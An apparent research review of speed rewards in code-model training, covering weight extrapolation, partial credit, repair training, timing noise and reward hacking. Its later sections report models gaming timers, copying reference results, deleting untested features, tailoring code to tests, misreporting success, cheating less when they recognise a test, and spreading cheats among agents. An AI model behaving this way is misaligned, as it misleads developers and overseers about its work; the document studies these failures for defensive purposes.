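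The training also produced more very slow programs. The table sorts the results by running time after eight rounds, with the published percentages converted into numbers of problems:

| Result, out of 300 problems | Original model | Afterburner |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than every human solution | 2 | 24 |
| Within the human range | 81 | 139 |
| Slower than every human solution | 1 | 22 |
| Failed the tests | 216 | 115 |

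The share of problems with a correct program slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%. Some increase is expected when a model solves more problems, because only programs that pass the tests can count as slow. But the increase is also large among correct programs, from 1 of 84 to 22 of 185. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an untrained comparison model, solved almost as many problems, 182, and was slower than every human solution on only two.

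Du and colleagues attribute the slow programs to the wider exploration that also produced the very fast ones. The reward may also have contributed. Tests could run for up to 90 seconds, and a correct program that took the full 90 seconds would still earn at least 0.15 in the example above, far more than a broken one. The reward also measures improvement over an existing program, while at test time the model has to write the first version from scratch. If that version uses a poor algorithm, several rounds of small improvements may still leave it slower than every human solution.

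None of this shows that rewarding speed made the model's code slower, because the comparison is with the original model, not with a copy trained for correctness alone. Such a copy might have produced as many slow programs or more.

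## Can the habit be corrected without stricter tests?

Zheng and colleagues also tried three remedies that use only the tests they already had. One edits the weights of finished models, another gives partial credit for handling larger inputs, and the last trains the model to repair its failed programs.

### Subtracting one model from another

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, 32 billion of them in the larger model here. Because the loosely and strictly trained models had the same starting point and training problems, the difference between their weights should come from the tests, apart from the randomness of training. Zheng and colleagues treat this difference as a direction towards slow code:

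v = θ_loose − θ_strict,

where θ stands for all of a model's weights. They then build new models with

θ_α = (1 − α)·θ_loose + α·θ_strict = θ_strict − (α − 1)·v.

Setting α to 0 gives the loose model, and setting it to 1 gives the strict one. Values in between blend the two, which is called interpolation. Values outside that range extrapolate, moving past the strict model and away from slow code if α is above 1, or past the loose model if α is below 0. For example, if a weight is 0.30 in the loose model and 0.28 in the strict one, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.29 and α = 2 sets it to 0.26. Calculating the new weights requires no further training.

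The idea comes from *Editing models with task arithmetic* (2023), which subtracted a model's original weights from its weights after training on a task. Adding this difference to a model improved it on the task, and researchers could also combine or reverse such differences. Subtracting one trained model's weights from another's has an advantage here, because whatever both models learned about solving contest problems should largely cancel out.

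Extrapolating beyond two trained models is not guaranteed to produce a working model, but other research makes it less surprising when it does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that most weights move in nearly straight lines during this kind of training, so extending the lines can replace some of the training. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, matched or nearly matched full training on mathematics by extending the first 15% to 20% of a run. But both studies extend a single run towards more of the same training, and neither involves steering a habit such as writing slow code.

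### What the new models did

Blending reproduced the trade-off between slow programs and wrong ones. As α rose from 0 to 1, resource-limit failures on hard problems fell, correctness failures rose and the share solved stayed nearly flat. Blending required two training runs and gave about the same range of behaviour as the six separate runs.

The trend continued past the strict model, where there were fewer resource-limit failures and more correctness failures than in any trained model. The trend appeared in all three 32B settings and in the 7B model, and was clearest in agentic coding.

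Zheng and colleagues compared the strict model with the extrapolated model at α = 2 to see whether correct programs also became faster. They timed both models' programs on the five largest tests of each medium or hard problem that both had solved. Over 141 problems, the extrapolated model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average (geometric mean, 95% interval 1.04 to 1.27). On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, the extrapolated model's programs were 1.30 times as fast, and they were the faster ones 71% of the time.

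The 1.30 is probably somewhat inflated because this group contains the problems on which the strict model's program happened to be slow. The speed of a model's programs varies from attempt to attempt, so a second attempt by the same model would probably have been faster too. This bias does not affect the 1.14.

A language model then examined pairs in which the extrapolated model's program was more than 5% faster. It attributed 47.9% of the improvements to a better algorithm or data structure and 32.7% to faster input and output or other constant-factor savings. For the speed reward tested by Chambon and colleagues, the share of algorithmic gains was 13%, though the two judges used different categories. A direction derived from large tests would plausibly affect the choice of algorithm more than one derived from ranking programs that are all fairly fast.

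### What extrapolation costs

Extrapolation makes the code faster but less often correct, as stricter training does. The share of problems solved stays nearly flat only for α between about −0.5 and 1.5. Outside that range it drops, mostly because the model reaches its length limit before finishing an answer, so the sandbox receives nothing it can parse. The stable range is narrower for the 7B model.

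The speed comparison used α = 2, which lies outside the flat range. It also covered only problems that both models solved, so it left out any that the extrapolated model could no longer solve. A developer would probably have to choose a smaller α and accept a smaller speedup.

The method also still needs the full tests to train the strict model, though it avoids the need to write even stricter ones. In principle, a developer who had only small and medium inputs could train one model on each and extrapolate towards large ones, but Zheng and colleagues report no such experiment. Training the loose model also takes extra compute, roughly 11,000 GPU-hours for one 32B pure-reasoning run.

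The method also works better for some habits than for others. The same researchers blended a 7B model trained to succeed on a single attempt with one trained to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Blending again produced a smooth transition between the two models' behavior, but the most extreme extrapolated models did worse on both measures.

### Where the habit sits in the network

A more targeted edit might do less damage, but the loose and strict models differ by similar amounts in nearly all of the 32B model's 64 layers, which process the text one after another. Within each layer, the differences are also spread over many patterns of change, and the ten strongest account for only 10% to 19% of the total.

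This need not conflict with the result from Wei and colleagues, who found that one direction per weight matrix captured most of the gain from training. They measured whether a matrix keeps moving in the same direction during a run, which it can do even if that direction is a complicated pattern of changes.

To find out which layers matter, Zheng and colleagues built hybrids by swapping layers between the two models. Swapping only the first 16 or only the last 16 layers barely changed the number of timeouts. Swapping the middle 32 reproduced the whole difference, and swapping just eight of those, an eighth of the network, reproduced about half of it. Hybrids with fewer timeouts still gave more wrong answers, so finding the right layers did not remove the trade-off. The researchers suggest restricting training to some layers to get a more precise direction, but they have not tested this.

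Another option is to alter the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) does this for reward hacking in general, using a direction learned from 108 passages of reasoning in which a model commits to a hack. Slow code would be harder to correct this way, because the reasoning behind a brute-force program often contains no such commitment.

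### Pooling models along the trade-off

A developer can use several models with different values of α and pick from their answers. This helps because the models don't all solve the same problems. Models with neighbouring values of α share more than 80% of the problems they solve, while those at α = −2 and α = 3 share about 55%.

The pooled models solved 88 of the 123 hard problems at least once, compared with 66 for the best single model. Blended models solved 13 of the 22 additional problems, and extrapolated models solved the other nine. Some of this gain is luck, because each added model means more attempts.

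With the total fixed at 250 attempts per problem, a pool of five models raised the chance of at least one success by 3.3% over the best single model. Even this figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the pool on the same problems they used to evaluate it. On newer problems, pools chosen this way helped only if the models could make many attempts and submit many of the results.

A user usually wants one program, so Zheng and colleagues filtered the 250 attempts with each problem's public tests and submitted one that passed. With this filter, the pool's lead on the original problems was about two percentage points. Public tests are usually small examples, so the filter should remove wrong programs more reliably than slow ones.

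### Partial credit for larger inputs

The second remedy changes the reward during training. It sets six caps on input length, and a program earns a sixth of a point for each cap under which it passes every test. If a program passes every test with inputs up to 10,000 characters but fails on a longer input, it passes under three caps and earns 3/6.

This makes the new reward the average of the six pass-or-fail rewards from the earlier experiment:

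R_partial = (R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅ + R₆ + R_∞)/6.

The earlier example of 16 rollouts, in which brute force is correct more often than the efficient method, shows the consequence. Suppose the correct brute-force programs pass under the four lower caps and time out under the other two, and the incorrect programs fail even the smallest tests. Each of the four looser rewards then gives brute force a sum of advantages of +1.5, and each of the two stricter ones gives −1.5. Under partial credit the sum is

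(4 × 1.5 − 2 × 1.5)/6 = +0.5,

which still favours brute force, only less strongly. If none of the efficient programs is correct, the sum rises to +2, whereas the strict reward would teach nothing. Partial credit does let the model learn from very hard problems, but here it teaches the slow method.

Zheng and colleagues make a similar argument with the formula for idealised training under a KL penalty. In that formula, a program's probability depends on the exponential of its reward, so averaging rewards amounts to multiplying probabilities. The best model under partial credit is therefore the geometric mean of the six best models under the separate rewards:

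π*_partial ∝ (π*₂ · π*₃ · π*₄ · π*₅ · π*₆ · π*_∞)^(1/6).

The new model is completely determined by the six old ones, which suggests that its behaviour will fall within the range of theirs. This does not prove it, even for idealised training, because a geometric mean of models need not behave like a mixture of them.

The results supported the argument. Partial credit gave the 32B model a smoother reward during training but did not raise the final share of problems solved, and the model ended up on the existing trade-off. The researchers also tried a continuous version, in which credit rises with the logarithm of the shortest input that makes a program fail, but it did slightly worse.

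Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. In four comparisons covering three models, partial credit changed pass@1 by −2.2 to +0.3 points. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts fell by 1.7 to 2.3 points in every comparison. Giving harder tests more weight, which is closer to credit by input size, did not help either.

They also looked for the cause in 392 problems on which no attempt passed every test. A language model compared each failed program with a correct one and labelled it either a near miss or a dead end, such as an inefficient method. Of the 318 problems with both kinds, 116 had a dead end that passed more tests than the best near miss. That share varied with the judge and its instructions, but stayed between 29% and 37% in every version they tried. The time limit was at least ten seconds, so their tests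 probably put little pressure on speed, and these results are better evidence about partial credit in general than about slow code.

### Training on failed programs

The third remedy gives the model information beyond the pass-or-fail rewards, while the other two only rearrange what those rewards already contain. When a program fails during training, Zheng and colleagues create a new prompt with the problem, the failed program and a summary of how it failed. The prompt also includes advice to check unusual cases after a wrong answer, or to consider a better algorithm or data structure after a timeout. It doesn't include the hidden tests. The model may start over with a different program.

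The model's attempts at this prompt form a separate group with their own advantages, so a successful repair does not reinforce the failed program before it. By contrast, *MURPHY* (2025), an earlier extension of GRPO to failed programs and test feedback, passes credit back to earlier attempts.

Repair training gives the model extra practice on problems it failed, and that practice could help even if the model weren't shown its failed program. To test this, the researchers trained a control model with the same number of extra attempts, but from a fresh prompt. The table shows the results for the 32B model.

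| | Ordinary training | Retries only | Repair training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure reasoning** | | | |
| All problems, pass@1 | 61.5% | 61.2% | 62.6% |
| Hard problems, pass@1 | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.9% |
| Hard problems, solved within five attempts | 46.5% | 48.4% | 45.8% |
| Failed programs for hard problems, repaired in one attempt | 14.1% | 14.2% | 17.9% |
| **Tool use** | | | |
| All problems, pass@1 | 64.5% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
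| Hard problems, pass@1 | 34.6% | 34.7% | 36.2% |
| Hard problems, solved within five attempts | 52.0% | 54.8% | 52.9% |
| Failed programs for hard problems, repaired in one attempt | 15.5% | 13.4% | 16.3% |

In pure reasoning, the model clearly became better at repair. Its solve rate across all problems was 1.4 percentage points higher than the control's, but the two did equally well on hard problems, where the trade-off appears. With five attempts, the control did better in both settings, perhaps because repair training makes a model's attempts more similar.

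The tool-use gains are small compared with the variation between evaluations. The researchers report that gains in writing new programs were less consistent outside the 32B pure-reasoning setting, and they call the evidence exploratory.

Both repair training and the control reduced resource-limit failures in pure reasoning, but only repair training also reduced correctness failures. This would avoid the trade-off, but the improvement was probably slight, because the two models solved almost the same share of hard problems.

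*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) helps explain the mixed results. It finds that ordinary training in code generation raises a model's pass rate but does not improve its ability to repair programs, and often harms that ability. This fits the control, which got plenty of extra practice but did not get better at repair.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) questions whether showing a model its failed program helps at all. Verma tested small models on short programming tasks without training them to repair programs. With up to eight retries, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of the tasks when it started afresh each time, but only 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test output. At 7 billion parameters, the difference almost disappeared. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when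 they started afresh.

Small edits are particularly unlikely to make a brute-force program fast enough, because it usually needs a different algorithm. Repair training may teach a model to abandon its first approach, but Zheng and colleagues do not report separate repair rates for timeouts and wrong answers.

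## What new errors and cheats appear once time is measured?

A time check makes the reward depend on a measurement that varies between runs, even when the program's output stays the same. A model can also earn reward by lowering the measured time without making the program faster.

### Timing the same program twice

When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged code on busy training machines, its rank shifted by an average of 41.2 points, enough to move a program from the fastest 20% to the slower half. Strong and weak solutions differ by about 47 points on the ranking measure they eventually chose, so the noise was nearly as large as the difference they wanted to detect.

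One attempt to convert running times from the training machines into the times the same programs took on an isolated cluster used fitted formulas. On 36,660 pairs of measurements, these formulas predicted new times less accurately than guessing the average would have.

They therefore timed all programs on the isolated cluster, where a program's score varied by only about three points between repeated measurements. But the whole cluster still runs faster at some times than at others. Suppose every program takes 1.2 times as long as usual, plus 0.05 seconds, at a busy moment. A program that normally takes 0.50 seconds then takes 0.65, and it looks slower than a 0.60-second program timed at a quiet moment. Subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 1.2 recovers the 0.50.

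Chambon and colleagues correct for this drift with a formula of the same kind. In their evaluations, they rerun human solutions alongside the model's programs to measure the cluster's current speed. The correction raised the agreement between stored and fresh measurements from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means both rank the programs in the same order. It can remove a slowdown that affects every program equally, but not a random delay that affects only one.

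Uncorrected timing noise can look like a large speedup. Chambon and colleagues cite PIE, an earlier dataset of slow and fast versions of programs, where identical code could appear 1.91 times as fast. Counting the instructions a program executes would avoid much of the noise, but a program that executes fewer instructions doesn't always finish sooner.

### How a busy machine fails a good program

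Suppose the time limit is half a second and the model writes eight programs. Four give wrong answers. The other four are correct and take 0.42 seconds on a quiet machine, so they pass there, and each has an advantage of +0.5.

Suppose two of the correct programs run while the machine is 25% slower, so they take 0.525 seconds and time out. The average reward falls to 0.25, so the two correct programs that finish in time get +0.75 each and the two that time out get −0.25 each. Training now discourages two programs that are as good as the two it reinforces, and the total push towards the correct method falls from +2 to +1. If all four run during the slow period, every program scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, even though half the programs were good.

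The more tests there are, the more likely a good program is to time out by chance on at least one, which is enough to lose an all-or-nothing reward. If a good program has a 2% chance of timing out on each of 15 stress tests, it fails at least one of them about 26% of the time. Allowing timeouts on up to a tenth of the tests, as Chambon and colleagues do with their two-second filter, would cut that to about 3.5%.

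Noise matters much less when the limit only has to separate brute force from an efficient algorithm. In the earlier comparison with 200,000 numbers and a two-second limit, the efficient program would fail only on a machine more than five times slower, and the brute-force program would pass only on a machine ten times faster. Noise is mainly a problem when developers want to reward moderate differences in speed.

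Those stricter rewards also leave more groups without a training signal, because every rollout in the group gets the same reward. When Chambon and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with pass-or-fail rewards that required speed, this happened in about 40% to 50% of groups at the start of training, usually because every rollout had failed.

To compensate, they drew more rollouts per problem and used larger training batches, so that each timing error had less influence on an update. Depending on the reward, the larger batches produced relative improvements of 10% to 25% in correctness and up to 60% in the share of attempts that were both correct and in the fastest 30%. They also discarded rollouts more than 30 training steps old, because the state of the sandbox might have changed since, and this improved results by another 5%.

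Faster code is somewhat protected from timing noise because it finishes further below the time limit. When the researchers evaluated their models in a degraded sandbox, models trained for speed scored up to two to three times as high as models trained only for correctness, depending on the criterion.

### Machine load and the scores of coding agents

Hardware also affects the scores of agents that are already trained. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal, with six allocations of computing resources. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the study, scores differed by six percentage points between the smallest allocation and the largest. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mainly reduced measurement error by preventing spurious failures. Beyond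 that, the extra resources let agents solve problems they could not solve before.

The developers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, processor capacity and memory than necessary, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a limit of eight hours, which frontier models rarely or never reach. (This limit covers all of an agent's work on a task, not one run of a program it writes.)

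This reduces noise by removing the time pressure, which makes sense for a benchmark that measures whether agents can do a task at all. A developer who wants fast code can't use the same approach, because a limit so loose that it never affects the score leaves slow code unpenalized, as it was when running time wasn't checked.

Scores also vary when the hardware stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. An agent's score from a single run through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. If an agent runs through the benchmark once on each of two machines, a six-point difference between the scores could therefore be chance.

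### Making code look faster than it is

Under a pass-or-fail reward, a model that can solve a problem honestly gains nothing by cheating. If the reward keeps rising with speed, the same model can gain by cheating, because skipping the work is usually faster than any way of doing it.

Suppose the reward is the measured speedup and has no upper limit. Seven honest programs are twice as fast as the original, and an eighth tampers with the timing to get a measured speedup of 1,000. The average reward is 126.75. Relative to that average, the cheat's advantage is about +873 and each honest program's is about −125, so training pushes the model away from every honest solution. If every program measured as at least twice as fast received a fixed reward of 1, all eight would score the same and the cheat would gain no advantage. A fixed reward prevents this advantage only if honest programs can reach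 the threshold.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw this kind of cheating in a task on speeding up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The score depends on how long the script takes, and the finished model has to stay close to the one the original script produces. A script can therefore score well by copying the existing result instead of fine-tuning a model, because copying takes almost no time. METR reported that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, cheated in nearly every run of this task.

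In a small replication, o3 cheated in all ten runs, even when the prompt forbade it to copy the reference model. When the prompt warned that cheating would lead to disqualification, it cheated in three of ten. The exact rates are uncertain with so few runs, but a misunderstanding of the task clearly doesn't explain the cheating. This is quite different from writing a slow program for a prompt that never mentions speed.

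The largest audit of this behaviour covers GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up real software libraries. A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. GSO's developers gave GPT-5 each model's patch, the tests and the expert's patch, asked it several times whether the model's patch was a hack, and took a majority vote. They tuned GPT-5's instructions by checking hundreds of cases by hand.

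On average, GPT-5 judged about 30% of the attempts to be hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, so the tests caught fewer than half of the hacks. Most of the hacks that passed then failed the speed requirement, because crude tricks rarely matched the expert's speedup, but hacks that met both requirements still made up 1% to 5% of attempts. When the developers penalised hacks on the leaderboard, o3 fell from second place to sixth.

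The reported cases differ a lot. In one, o3 arranged for the benchmark to load a different copy of the library, so the benchmark didn't time the code o3 was supposed to improve. In another, a Gemini model made a library faster by removing a time-consuming feature that no test covered.

A third case looks more like a bad shortcut than a deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to detect whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, because a program can fetch consecutive rows about 100 times faster. Its patch checked only the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes that check, so the program would return rows 0 to 4, with row 3 in place of row 7. The tests contained no list of this kind.

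It's hard to say whether the model knew better, and for some purposes it doesn't matter. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that an evaluation is no longer valid when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. A developer who reads that patch's running time as a gain in efficiency is mistaken either way.

The removed feature shows how rewarding speed can create a new case of reward hacking by omission. A speed reward gives the model a reason to delete working code that it didn't have before, because it can gain by dropping anything that takes time but isn't tested, such as input validation or support for rare formats. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of pay predicts the same pattern.

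Kernels, the programs that run on graphics processors, are especially prone to false timings. The main processor hands work to the graphics processor and continues without waiting for it to finish, so a timer that stops too early misses most of the work. In another METR task, o3 wrote a "fast" kernel that interfered with the timing and returned an answer the grader had already computed. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its automated system had written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. It later acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check.

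Newer models still sometimes game speed measurements. In November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a Terminal-Bench task on speeding up a library for analysing networks (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The task had known flaws, and peralice raised the target score so that the model could not reach it easily. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tailored its optimisations to the test data. This was a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

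### How often current models cheat

The newest models from some developers cheat much less on ordinary tasks than older ones do. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test and gives further results. The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

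| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top of the table is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise. The scenarios are everyday agent tasks, not optimisation tasks, so a model that rarely cheats on them may still cheat when its score depends on a timer.

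Cheating rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. On a benchmark that peralice is helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, whereas Gray Swan found that the two models cheated at the same rate. In one of peralice's environments, designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If newer models behave better when they recognise a test, low cheating rates on public benchmarks may understate how often they cheat elsewhere.

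Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, an agent removed a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The study did not look for faked speed. Misrepresentation could well be more common in optimisation tasks, because ordinary users seldom give an agent a score to maximise.

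Agents that work in teams can also learn to cheat from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Catching a faked speedup may not be enough if other agents can still see how it worked.

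### Neglected speed or faked speed?

Models also cheat on correctness tests, so leaving speed out of the reward prevents faked timings but not other kinds of cheating. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench whose tests check only whether a fix works. In 63% of the problems that Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked access to the project's history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

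The looked-up fixes account for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points, so Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved most of those problems without looking up the fixes. Even under pass-or-fail tests, a model may take a shortcut it doesn't need, perhaps because its training rewarded any solution that passed.

Reinforcement learning may make models more likely to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, including some performance optimisation tasks, and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, cheated much more often than the related model DeepSeek-V3 on the same tasks. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and their training differed in more than the reward.

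A slow but correct program is usually less harmful than one that fakes its speed, because its user notices when a large input takes too long. The program that fakes its speed may return wrong rows or lack a feature, and its excellent measured time gives the user a reason to trust it. Slow code could still be the more common problem, since it requires no trick and can affect every task where the slow method is easier to get right.

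A time check is easier to game when the model can tamper with the timer. In contest-style training, the model can submit a program as text for a separate machine to run and time. If the model has no other access to that machine, it has few ways to falsify the time, though its program can still exploit predictable test inputs or flaws in the judge. An agent that optimises a software library often works in the same environment as the tests and the timer, so it has many more ways to falsify the time.

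Stress tests with generous time limits are a fairly safe way to stop brute force because they tolerate noise and offer no extra reward for a time close to zero. Rewarding every gain in speed carries more risk of errors and cheating, so it needs stronger checks. A developer can rerun the fastest programs on fresh inputs, on a machine the model has never had access to, and compare their outputs with those of a trusted slow solution.
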